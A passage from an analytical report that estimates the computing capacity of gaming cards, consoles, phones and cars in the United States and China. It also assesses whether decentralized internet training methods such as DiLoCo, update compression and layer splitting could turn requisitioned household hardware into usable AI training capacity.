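### Cards in the United States and China

Neither source gives national totals, so both routes require assumptions to estimate them. For the shipment route, suppose households own 80% of the 325 million cards and laptop GPUs, or 260 million. In the Steam survey, 39.5% of users have their software set to English and 21.9% to Simplified Chinese. Many of the English users live outside the United States. If Americans make up between half and two-thirds of them, the United States has 20% to 26% of the world's gaming cards. For China, a range of 20% to 30% allows for the many Chinese players who use stores other than Steam.

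The population-based estimate requires a guess at how many people own a computer with a separate GPU, because Valve publishes percentages but not the number of machines. The table uses 10% to 20% of 340 million Americans and 3% to 7% of 1.4 billion Chinese.

| Route | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments × 5 years × household share × national share | 52–68 million | 52–78 million |
| Population × ownership | 34–68 million | 42–98 million |
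| Value used here, with range | 55 million (35–70) | 65 million (40–100) |

The two methods give overlapping estimates, but this is weak confirmation because each relies on an assumed percentage that could be wrong by half. A national survey of gaming hardware, or tax and customs records that a government could consult, would improve the estimate more than further work on graphics card speeds.

DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026) ranks the ten most common cards, which narrows down the shares missing from the other reports. Weighted by share, those ten average about 33 teraFLOP/s (own calculation). But the list omits fast cards that are individually rare. The RTX 5070 Ti had a 1.78% share in July, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026), and the RTX 5090 had 0.6% in December 2025, according to Tech4Gamers' *Steam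 Hardware Survey Records First-Ever Appearance of AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs*. Adding these two and the RTX 5080 raises the average to 43 teraFLOP/s. The first average is weighted too heavily toward cheap cards and the second toward expensive ones, so the average for all separate GPUs probably lies between them, and the midpoint is 38 teraFLOP/s.

At that average, American gaming cards have a raw capacity of 55 million × 38 teraFLOP/s, or about 2.1e21 FLOP/s. This equals 2.1 million H100e (range 1.2 to 3.0 million). Chinese cards have a capacity of 2.5 million H100e (range 1.3 to 4.3 million; own calculations). Together, the two countries have about 120 million cards with a capacity of 4.6 million H100e. As a rough check, 100 million cards at 40 teraFLOP/s would provide 4 million H100e.

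Using the same average for both countries is a simplification. US export rules have restricted sales of Nvidia's fastest gaming cards to China since 2023, which should lower the Chinese average somewhat.

Using advertised speeds would introduce an error much larger than any of these uncertainties. It would multiply the American figure by 8 to 16, giving 17 to 34 million H100e, and wrongly suggest that American gamers own about as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world.

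### The best tenth of the cards

The fastest tenth of separate GPUs holds an estimated 26% of the raw capacity of all such cards, or 23% to 30% for the range of average speeds above (own calculation). Nvidia's GPUs are in 72% of the surveyed machines and AMD's, many of which are integrated, are in another 19%, so separate GPUs must be in 72% to 91%. A reasonable guess is 85%, which would put the fastest tenth in 8.5% of machines. The RTX 5090, 5080 and 5070 Ti make up about half of that tenth. The estimate assumes the rest are as fast as the RTX 4070 Ti, at 80 teraFLOP/s, which makes the average for the tenth 98 teraFLOP/s.

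In the United States, that would be 5.5 million cards with about 540,000 H100e, and in China 6.5 million with about 640,000. A state that used only these cards would deal with a tenth as many owners, and most of the cards would have at least 12 GB of memory, but it would give up three-quarters of the raw capacity. Excluding the slowest cards would lose almost no capacity. The GTX 1650 is in one in 41 surveyed machines, but at about 6 teraFLOP/s each, these cards provide less than half a percent of the total.

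The estimate for the best tenth depends heavily on the number of RTX 5090s, and that count is unreliable. The RTX 3060 had a 6.53% share in the December 2025 survey, nearly twice its share in November 2026, so the two surveys must have sampled or classified machines differently.

### Consoles, other computers, phones and cars

A current games console is close to a mid-range gaming PC. The PlayStation 5 has a stated peak of about 10 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits and can run twice as fast at 16 bits. Its 16 GB of memory serves both the main processor and the GPU. The Xbox Series X is slightly faster and the Series S less than half as fast, so 18 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits is a plausible average. Americans probably own 40 to 60 million consoles of this generation. China banned console sales for over a decade, and its players mostly use PCs and phones, so the number assumed for China is only 2 to 10 million.

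Computers with integrated graphics are far more numerous but much slower. Excluding Apple's machines, 54.9 million ship worldwide each quarter, or 1.1 billion over five years at the current rate. Perhaps half of these computers belong to households, and some integrated GPUs go unused because the computer also has a gaming card. A typical integrated GPU might reach 2 to 6 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

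Macs are not much faster on average, but their GPUs can use nearly all of the computer's main memory, and the most expensive Macs have hundreds of gigabytes. A few of those can hold AI models too large for any gaming card, though they add very little raw capacity.

Phones are individually much weaker than gaming cards but far more numerous. China has about a billion of them, and at an assumed 2 teraFLOP/s each they add almost as much raw capacity as all Chinese gaming cards. Phone makers also advertise TOPS (trillions of operations per second), but this figure usually describes a separate circuit that handles 8-bit whole numbers and is suited to running finished models. Counting that circuit as training hardware would repeat the mistake with the RTX 5090.

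The same caution applies to cars with automated-driving chips. Their makers quote 8-bit speeds in the hundreds of TOPS, but 16-bit speeds range from a few to about 40 teraFLOP/s, depending on the design. China has more of these cars than the United States because its manufacturers have put the chips into cheap models.

| Class | Devices, US (millions) | Devices, China (millions) | Dense 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Typical memory | H100e, US (millions) | H100e, China (millions) |
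|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards and laptop GPUs | 55 (35–70) | 65 (40–100) | 38 (33–43) | 8–16 GB | 2.1 (1.2–3.0) | 2.5 (1.3–4.3) |
| Consoles | 50 (40–60) | 5 (2–10) | 18 (15–20) | 10–16 GB, shared | 0.9 (0.6–1.2) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| PCs with integrated graphics | 120 (80–160) | 150 (100–200) | 4 (2–6) | 8–16 GB, shared | 0.5 (0.2–1.0) | 0.6 (0.2–1.2) |
| Apple computers | 40 (30–50) | 10 (5–15) | 5 (3–8) | 8–24 GB, shared | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.1 (0.0–0.1) |
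| Phones | 300 (250–350) | 1,100 (900–1,300) | 2 (1–4) | 4–12 GB, shared | 0.6 (0.3–1.4) | 2.2 (0.9–5.2) |
| Cars with AI chips | 5 (3–8) | 15 (10–25) | 20 (5–40) | 8–64 GB | 0.1 (0.0–0.3) | 0.3 (0.1–1.0) |
| Total | | | | | 4.4 (2.3–7.3) | 5.7 (2.5–12.0) |

All the H100e figures in the table are this report's own calculations, and every row except the first rests mainly on assumed inputs. The range for each total runs from the sum of all the low values to the sum of all the high values, so it is probably too wide. If the errors in the device classes are independent, the ranges narrow to about 3.3 to 5.8 million H100e for the United States and 3.9 to 9.3 million for China.

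China's larger total depends on phones. Without phones and cars, the United States has 3.7 million H100e and China 3.2 million, a difference well within the error of these estimates. Gaming cards make up a little under half of each national total, with 2.1 million H100e in the United States and 2.5 million in China. These figures are the more useful starting point, because gaming cards are the only class that combines high speed, separate memory and an operating system on which owners can already run AI software without the maker's permission.

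### How earlier estimates hold up

AI Impacts based its estimate on spending rather than shipments or surveys. It multiplied the money spent on GPUs each year by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year, and removed the chips that had probably failed. Its estimate for all the world's GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips) in early 2023 was 3.98e21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41e21 to 7.77e21. TPUs contributed under 1% of the total.

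That figure is for 32-bit arithmetic. The cards in Nvidia's tables run dense 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so the comparable figure would be about 8e21 FLOP/s, or 8 million H100e. At 38 teraFLOP/s each, the 325 million cards and laptop GPUs estimated above for 2026 would provide 12 million H100e. Growth of about 12% a year would account for the difference (own calculation). The two estimates agree to within a factor of two despite using methods with little in common, but the match is looser than it looks because AI Impacts also counted data-centre GPUs and may have included the integrated ones in Apple's devices. AI Impacts also could not check the market figures it started from, because consulting firms sell the details.

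An older estimate on an internet forum was much lower, at 1.2e21 FLOP/s. It was based on five years of sales at 12 million cards a year, with 20 teraFLOP/s per card. The sales figure seems too low, probably because it was for a quarter rather than a year. Jon Peddie Research counted 11.47 million desktop cards in the second quarter of 2021 and 12.7 million in the third. Four times as many cards would give 4.8e21 FLOP/s. The 20 teraFLOP/s figure, for an RTX 2080, also leaves out the card's tensor cores, and including them would roughly double the total to nearly 10e21. That may be too high, because the RTX 2080 was expensive and most people owned slower cards.

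The same discussion included a count of the small chips in phones, appliances and other devices. If 27 billion chips are sold each year and each runs at 10 gigaFLOP/s, five years of sales would match the author's figure for graphics cards. Another participant objected that most such chips run at about a tenth of that speed. Most of the chips counted are far weaker than a phone's, so the total is a very poor measure of what a state could use.

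Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, has said that the machines of Fortnite players amount to 30 gigawatts, according to Zuhair's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*. With 110 to 120 million monthly players, this works out to 250 to 273 watts each, which is reasonable for a gaming PC under load but too much for a phone or a handheld console. Zuhair notes that the figure is a total for the whole player base, not for machines running at the same time.

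The larger difficulty is that gaming hardware does much less AI work per gigawatt than data centres do. If each of 120 million players had an RTX 5070, which draws 250 watts, and nothing else in the computer used any power, the cards would draw 30 gigawatts and provide 7.4 million H100e. Data centres drawing 30 gigawatts would provide 24 to 36 million H100e at the 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt of the leading American sites (own calculation). Sweeney's figure is therefore an upper limit on electricity use, and treating it as a measure of AI capacity would overstate the players' hardware at least three to five times.

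### Growth and the memory shortage

Sales of new cards add to the fleet, and AI has begun to limit those sales. Data centres and graphics card makers compete for memory chips, which have become scarce and expensive. Peddie blames higher memory and component costs for the fall in card shipments in the third quarter of 2026, when shipments normally grow. Shipments were 6.6% lower than a year earlier. The firm's two November releases give different figures for the drop from the previous quarter, 9.9% in one and 4% in the other.

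Up to that point, the shortage had raised sales, because people hurried to buy before prices rose further. According to TechSpot's *GPU shipments surged 12% despite weaker PC demand and higher memory costs* (2026), shipments of discrete GPUs in the second quarter were 14.1% higher than a year earlier. Desktop card shipments in the first three quarters of 2026 were about 35 million, 7% more than in the same period of 2025 (arithmetic), although Peddie had, according to I-Connect007, expected the market for PCs and cards to shrink by almost 10% in 2026. A state that requisitioned cards at the end of 2026 would benefit from those early purchases.

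The effect on later years could be larger. Peddie now forecasts 33.6 million desktop cards for 2028, a quarter fewer than in 2025. Suppose a new card or laptop GPU averages 50 teraFLOP/s and a retired one 20, and that a fifth of the world's 325 million go out of use each year. Worldwide raw capacity would then grow by 19% a year at current sales of about 72 million a year, and by 11% if sales were a quarter lower (own calculation). Owners who can't afford a new card will probably keep the old one longer, which would reduce the slowdown but leave more slow, small-memory cards in use.

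Even the faster rate is far below that of frontier clusters, where the record for computing power more than triples each year. Jon Peddie Research estimated that 3.75 million data-centre GPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, up 29% from the previous quarter. If each counted as only one H100e, they would have nearly seven times the raw capacity of the desktop cards shipped in the same quarter (own calculation, again at 50 teraFLOP/s per card).

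Forecasts for the end of the shortage vary widely. UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) mentions one prediction that memory prices will fall sharply in mid-2027, an earlier expectation that they would stay high until at least 2028, and talk of 2030 from SK hynix, a major memory maker. If prices stay high until 2030, card makers will have a strong reason to keep putting 8 GB on cheap cards, and the fleet could get faster for years without gaining much memory.

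## Training one model across home internet connections

American gaming cards have a raw capacity of about 2.1 million H100e, against 1.475 million at Colossus 2, but they can't train one large model in the usual way because the model doesn't fit in a card's memory and home internet connections are too slow for the traffic between cards. Researchers have found ways around both problems, though most methods address only one. Methods that reduce traffic usually require each participant to hold the whole model, while methods that divide the model among small cards create a new kind of traffic.

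### What fits on a card

In a common set-up, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the parameter, because 16-bit numbers would round away many small updates
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, which determine how far each update moves the parameter

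Figures from a real run agree with this. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Pluralis, a company working on training over the internet, divided the model by layers, the successive steps in its calculations. One layer had about 800 megabytes of gradients and 2.4 gigabytes of parameters and running averages. That makes 3.2 gigabytes for roughly 200 million parameters, or 16 bytes per parameter (own calculation).

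The table applies the 16-byte rule to cards with different amounts of memory. People have trained the two smaller models over the internet, and the largest is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. All the figures are this report's own calculations, and they are optimistic because they leave no room for activations, the intermediate results that a network passes from layer to layer and reuses in the backward pass.

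| Card memory | Largest model on one card | Cards per copy, 7.5 billion parameters | Cards per copy, 72 billion | Cards per copy, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 0.5 billion | 15 | 144 | 1,342 |
| 12 GB | 0.75 billion | 10 | 96 | 895 |
| 16 GB | 1 billion | 8 | 72 | 671 |
| 24 GB | 1.5 billion | 5 | 48 | 448 |

About a third of the machines in the November Steam survey had 8 GB cards, which can train a model of half a billion parameters at most. Two methods make room for a larger model. The card can discard its activations and recalculate them later, which takes extra arithmetic. The computer can keep the 32-bit copy and the running averages in its main memory, which leaves 4 bytes per parameter on the card and allows a model up to four times as large (arithmetic). In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a later Pluralis run that used both methods. It required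 participants to have 80 GB of main memory, several times what a typical home computer has.

Even a single layer of a large model can be too big for some graphics cards. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, an early argument from Pluralis for this kind of training, Long (2024) puts one layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 2 GB in 16-bit numbers. By the rule above, training that layer would take about 16 GB, so it would fit on a 24 GB card, fill a 16 GB card and be too large for an 8 GB one. Long notes that software can also divide a layer into smaller operations, but each division adds more coordination.

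### What a home connection can carry

A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how far home connections fall short of conventional training. It assumes that home computers train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size and synchronise at every update:

1. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
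2. At each update, a participant sends 671 billion gradients of 32 bits each and receives as many back, for a total of about 43 trillion bits.
3. At 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for consumers, this takes about 8 days.
4. Repeating it 235,000 times takes about 5,000 years (5,300 without Epoch's rounding).

By the same method, Epoch AI finds that a home computer could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million parameters within ten minutes. Ten minutes is still very slow, since a data centre often completes a whole update in seconds.

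Suppose an RTX 5070 trains a model with a billion parameters at 30% of its peak speed and processes 100,000 tokens per update. Computing each update takes 32 seconds and the exchange takes 18 minutes, so the card is computing only about 3% of the time (own calculation).

### Exchanging results less often

The most influential remedy came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each replica train alone for a long stretch before it exchanges anything. One round goes as follows:

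1. All replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica makes many updates on its own share of the data. These are the inner steps, and replica $m$ ends up with parameters $\theta_m$.
3. Each replica calculates how far it has moved, $\theta - \theta_m$, and the participants average these differences.
4. An outer step treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the old parameters. The outer step has momentum, which means that part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over.
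5. Every replica takes the new parameters and begins again.

For $M$ replicas, the round amounts to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterStep}\left(\theta,\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta-\theta_m)\right)$$

In a test on web text, eight replicas performed as well as conventional training with 500 times less communication. That reduction cuts the 5,300 years in Epoch's example to about 11. For the RTX 5070, 500 inner steps take four and a half hours and the exchange still takes 18 minutes, so the card is computing 94% of the time (own calculations).

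With DiLoCo, home internet connections are fast enough to train a model that fits on a home graphics card. DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory each card needs, because each must hold a full copy of the model. The model's quality also falls as the number of copies grows.

The original method also leaves the connection idle for hours, then makes every replica wait while the whole model is transferred. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that spreads out the traffic. According to Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), it divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. Replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps late, which avoids much of the waiting.

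The two changes depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an experiment that merged results five steps late without dividing the parameters into fragments. Training a model of 1.5 billion parameters broke down after 500 to 900 steps, depending on the settings. A slow connection would also gain little from the delay alone. Five steps on the RTX 5070 take under three minutes, which would hide only 15% of an 18-minute exchange of the full model, but all of the exchange for a fragment containing a tenth of it (own calculation).

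### Letting replicas run at their own speed

In both versions, the replicas still synchronise together, so one slow or missing machine can delay the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this dependence by adding a central synchroniser, which waits only until a minimum number of replicas have reported, plus a short grace period if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more tokens, then sends out the updated fragment. A replica that stalls receives the updates it missed when it returns.

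The researchers tested the idea in simulations that assumed each chip fails once a year. A conventional run on 2.4 million chips spent only 18% of its time on useful work, or 40% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the same chips among 16 independent replicas raised the share to 86%.

A home computer that its owner switches off every night drops out 365 times as often as a chip in this simulation. But if each home holds its own replica of the model, the others can keep training when one drops out. The asynchronous version therefore answers one of the early objections to the idea, that home machines are unreliable, but each home must still hold the full model.

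The central machines could probably handle the traffic. If a million homes each sent a billion-parameter update at 4 bits per parameter every four and a half hours, the central machines would receive 500 terabytes per round, or about 250 gigabits per second (own calculation), which a large data centre can take in. But a billion-parameter model is too small to make use of so many homes. At 100,000 tokens per inner step and 500 inner steps, a million replicas would process 50 trillion tokens in a single round, over three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used in its entire training (own calculation). A fleet that large would need a larger model, which would not fit on home graphics cards.

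### Sending less at each exchange

Participants can also send less data in each exchange, most simply by using fewer bits per number. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run by Prime Intellect, exchanged 8-bit numbers, and the streaming version of DiLoCo uses 4-bit numbers. Compared with 32-bit numbers, these cut the traffic by factors of four and eight. Epoch AI estimates that streaming DiLoCo, with all its parts combined, reduces the load on the connection about 100-fold.

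A more drastic method sends only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Their program divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest in each block. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every change as a 32-bit number, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant stores whatever it leaves out and adds it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

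Covenant-72B combined this with 30 inner steps, which made uploads about 4,400 times smaller than sending everything at every update (own calculation). Downloads shrank much less because each participant fetched the changes of all the others. One participant's changes came to about 2 gigabytes per round, so each of 20 participants had to download nearly 40.

Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, with connections limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. At those speeds, the upload alone would take over two minutes and the download about ten (own calculation). The reported time fits connections eight times as fast, so they may have written megabits where they meant megabytes. If so, participants had download speeds of about 4 gigabits per second, far faster than an ordinary home connection.

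The download also grows with the number of participants. With a thousand participants, each would have to download 2 terabytes per round, so the state would need central servers to do the averaging and send back one result.

Compression reduces the bandwidth needed for training but not the memory. Epoch AI calculates that if INTELLECT-1 had used 4-bit numbers and sent only a quarter of them, its participants could have trained a model eight times as large, using about 64 times as much computing. But each replica of that 80-billion-parameter model would need 1.3 terabytes of memory, or more than fifty 24 GB cards (own calculation).

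### Splitting the layers

To get around the memory limit, developers can give each machine only a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes a piece of text and passes the resulting activations to the second, and so on to the last machine, which measures the error. The gradients then travel back along the same route. While one piece of text is at the fifth machine, others can be at the first four, so all the machines can stay busy.

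In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) adapted this for unreliable machines. Several machines hold the same group of layers, and each piece of text takes whatever route is available through the groups. If a machine disappears, the others take over its work. The researchers trained a model over connections slower than 200 megabits per second. It stored a billion parameters but reused them across layers, so it worked like a model of about 13 billion. They used rented data-centre chips that the cloud company could reclaim at any time.

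Splitting a model across machines creates network traffic at every step. In Snewin's example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model, the activations for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes. Sending them to the next machine at 100 megabits per second takes 5 seconds, while an RTX 3090 does its part of the calculation in under a tenth of a second. Passing through all 32 layers would take about three minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of such passes. DiLoCo's inner steps don't avoid this traffic, because a machine can't do anything until the activations arrive.

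Pluralis deals with this by changing the model, in a design it calls Protocol Models. In an ordinary network, the activations for each token are a list of several thousand numbers that can each vary independently. Pluralis restricts every layer so that its output is a combination of a small number of fixed patterns. The sender then transmits only how much of each pattern to use, and the receiver reconstructs the full list exactly. In the model that Avraham and colleagues describe, about 51 numbers replace 5,120, a 100-fold reduction. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model, the same reduction cuts the 5-second transfer to 0.05 seconds, about as long as the calculation takes.

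A drawback of the restriction is that the layers have fewer trainable parameters. Avraham and colleagues' model has 8.6 billion, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

Machines that hold the same layers must still synchronize their parameters. The Pluralis system averages 5% of them in the background after every 20 updates, so it averages each parameter once every 400 updates. For one layer of the larger model, each exchange transfers half a gigabit instead of 10.

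Layer splitting solves the memory problem, and the restricted activations solve most of the bandwidth problem that splitting creates. Wider models also make bandwidth less of a constraint, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations but quadruples the calculation, which leaves more time to send them. This helps less if a large model has to run on cards with very little memory, because each chain then needs more machines and messages take longer to travel along it. DeepSeek-V3 would need a chain of at least 448 cards with 24 GB each, whereas the longest chain in the runs below had 16 machines.

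### What people have trained so far

The table lists the main training runs that used these methods. An asterisk marks FLOP figures calculated for this report using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines | Household hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | No |
| Pluralis 7.5B | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6e21* | over 1,700 consumer-grade cards | Yes |
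| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23* | about 160 B200s in 20 groups | No |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1e22 | about 60 contributors at a time, plus Pluralis's own machines | Partly |

The most capable models trained over the internet used data-centre chips. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, with 100 inner steps between synchronisations, and exchanged data in 8-bit form. Each group of eight H100s worked for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 to 8 minutes synchronising. In its developers' own tests, the model performed roughly as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of computing, according to Epoch AI.

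Covenant-72B did much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored slightly lower than Llama 2 70B on some other tests. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) suggests that people would have been pleased to use a model like it in 2023 or 2024.

It was also open to anyone with the hardware, so its organisers had to guard against cheating. A validator program measured whether each participant's changes improved the model on a small sample of text. It penalised anyone whose changes helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them, which suggests copying. A state that compels people to take part would need checks at least as strict. A single replica needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory (own calculation), so each participant needed eight B200 chips,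 which no household has.

Admitting only approved participants doesn't guarantee a good model either. The company Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, this way. In Lidin and colleagues' comparison, it scored 24.2% on MMLU after 1.2 trillion tokens. Guessing would score about 25%, because each question on the test has four options.

Orion-100B, a larger model with split layers, has 100 billion parameters divided into 16 stages. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run on machines scattered around the world, each with a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Cruz puts the speed at about 65% of an equivalent data-centre set-up, but he is writing for the developer, and training speed early in a run doesn't show how good the final model will be. The network that trained Covenant-72B was preparing a trillion-parameter model in April 2026,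 according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz. A full copy of such a model would need 16 terabytes of memory, or about eleven of the servers that Covenant-72B's participants used (own calculation).

### The two runs closest to a requisition

Pluralis's training run for a 7.5-billion-parameter model is the best precedent for using household hardware. It lasted over three weeks, and many of the 303 active participants had connections slower than 100 megabits per second. Snewin reports that the model's error tracked that of a comparison run in a data centre.

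The run used very little computing power, however. Spread over three weeks, 1.6e21 FLOP comes to about 9e14 FLOP/s, which two or three H100s could deliver in a data centre (own calculation). A large number of participants can therefore add up to little computing power, but these figures don't give the output of a typical card, because the count of 1,700 covers the whole run and many cards were probably connected only briefly. The model was trained on only 36 billion tokens, about a twenty-eighth of INTELLECT-1's total. Exchanges often failed, and some machines averaged their results with only a tenth of their partners.

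The Pluralis-8B run of May and June 2026 was about ten times as fast, at 9e15 FLOP/s over 40 days (own calculation). Participants came and went throughout, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Around the 40,000th update, a large group left at once, and the model's error rose briefly before falling back. Per unit of peak speed, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model.

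Avraham and colleagues also compared the model with one trained in a data centre, which had slightly lower error. Both runs used the restricted activations and infrequent averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of scattered, unreliable machines but not any loss from those methods.

The run's hardware was better than what most households own. Participants needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and low latency to the rest of the network. Of the 330 machines, 55% had a consumer card, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090, 22% had the L40S, a data-centre chip, and the rest had professional workstation cards. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory and downloaded at 703 megabits per second. That much memory is normal in a server but very rare in a gaming PC, so many of the consumer cards were probably in rented servers.

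Pluralis also supplied much of the computing. Its machines ran the first and last groups of layers, which had 30% of the total peak speed, and it added four machines to each of the five middle groups. If those four were as fast as the machines in the first group, Pluralis provided over half of the total peak speed (own calculation). Only its machines did the averaging, because a participant who left halfway through would have spoiled the result for everyone in the group. The middle groups, where the outside participants worked, achieved about 20% of their peak speed, compared with 36% to 39% for the groups that Pluralis ran alone.

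The main difficulty for a state that wanted to use people's cards overnight is the time it took to join. A new participant usually downloaded an out-of-date copy of its layers and had to catch up. It received averages without training for 400 updates, then trained for another 100 without its parameters counting towards the averages. At about 50 seconds per update, this took nearly seven hours (own calculation), and anyone who dropped out and rejoined with an old copy had to repeat it. A card available from midnight to eight would spend most of that time catching up. A system for requisitioned hardware would have to shorten the process, perhaps by storing recent parameters in every region, or use only machines that stay on for days.

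### How far the networks are from a frontier site

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, achieved 9e17 FLOP/s in actual training. Assuming 8-bit training at 30% utilisation, it estimated that a leading site, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, could achieve about 3e20 FLOP/s, roughly 300 times as much. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could deliver 8.8e20 FLOP/s in November 2026. A network that had stayed at 9e17 FLOP/s would now have about one-thousandth of the largest site's computing power (own calculation).

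The true gap is probably wider, because 9e17 FLOP/s looks too high for the Covenant-72B run. With 20 participants, the run processed about 236 million tokens per 21-minute round, which works out to 8e16 FLOP/s. Even at peak speed, 160 B200s would reach only about 4e17 FLOP/s if each counts as 2.5 H100e, like the similar processors at Colossus 2. Epoch may have counted machines that did other work or waited in reserve. Colossus 2 is about 11,000 times faster than the network at 8e16 FLOP/s and nearly 100,000 times faster than the Pluralis-8B run (own calculations).

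The largest internet training runs have used about a thousand times less computing than Grok 4. Epoch AI found that such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and calculated that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Covenant-72B doesn't continue the faster trend, because its 4.8e23 FLOP is within the range of 6e22 to 6e23 that Epoch had already given in December 2025 for the largest runs.

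Epoch concludes that training runs of frontier size are technically feasible over the internet, and that developers' main problem is gathering enough machines. Based on the size of Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, it thinks the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade. A requisition would address the shortage of machines. However, Epoch's estimate covers any hardware that owners choose to contribute, and the most productive participants so far have contributed servers. Pluralis-8B, the closest example of a large run on home graphics cards, admitted about 60 outside machines at a time, while the fastest tenth of American gaming cards numbers about 5.5 million.

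## Converting raw capacity into usable capacity

Pluralis-8B got only 63% as much training per unit of peak speed as a data-centre cluster, even though its machines were well equipped. A national fleet of ordinary home computers would get less.

The table gives the share of capacity that remains after each loss. All the values are this report's estimates, based on the evidence below. The last two rows are alternatives. In the formula for usable capacity, $h_d$ covers hours, $r_d$ covers utilisation and memory, and $e_d$ covers drop-outs and replicas.

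| Discount | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours when the device is on and free | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Work that survives when machines drop out | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Utilisation relative to a data-centre chip | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Capacity in cards with enough memory | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Efficiency with 10,000 replicas | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Efficiency with 1,000,000 replicas | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

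### Hours when a device is on and free

The best evidence comes from volunteer computing. Anderson's figure for desktops is 60%, and the SETI@home measurements support it. Multiplying the shares of time that the machines were on, allowed to compute and free of other work gives 61% (own calculation). Anderson's figure for mobile devices is 40%, and BOINC runs on them only when they are plugged in and fully charged.

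A requisition would probably get fewer hours from each machine than volunteer computing did. Anderson and Fedak counted only machines that had completed work in the previous two weeks, which leaves out those that people rarely switch on. SETI@home needed just 32 megabytes of memory, and 72% of volunteers let it run while they were using the computer. Training fills a graphics card's memory, so it has to stop before the owner can play a game.

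The central value is 0.5, or 12 hours a day. The low value is 0.3, or about seven hours a night. The high value is 0.8, which is close to the 81% of the time that SETI@home's program was running and would require most owners to leave their machines on day and night.

### Work lost when machines drop out

SETI@home machines stayed with the project for 91 days on average. If a machine stays that long, is available 60% of the time and needs seven hours to join, as in Pluralis-8B, it spends about half a percent of its working hours joining (own calculation). Owners who leave for good therefore reduce usable capacity far less than nightly interruptions do.

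A DiLoCo replica can rejoin faster, because it only needs the current parameters. But if the owner takes the card back mid-round, the card loses all its work since the last exchange. For the RTX 5070 with 500 inner steps, a round lasts four and a half hours, so an interruption at a random moment loses over two hours of work on average. With 30 inner steps, the average loss falls to eight minutes, but the card must exchange results every 16 minutes, which a home connection can manage only if the updates are heavily compressed (own calculations).

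When machines share out the layers of a model, the speed lost when some leave depends on how quickly others take over their layers. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of records of cloud machines arriving and leaving. When machines stayed with their original layers, the system averaged 83% of the best possible speed. It had fallen to 45% by the last hour because some layers had too few machines. Moving machines between layers every five minutes raised the average to 96%.

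The high value of 0.95 assumes short rounds or quick reassignment, and the central value of 0.85 allows for some failures of both. The low value assumes that rejoining takes up half of each session. With nightly interruptions, the Pluralis-8B procedure would leave only one hour in eight for useful work, or about 0.13 (own calculation).

### Utilisation of consumer cards

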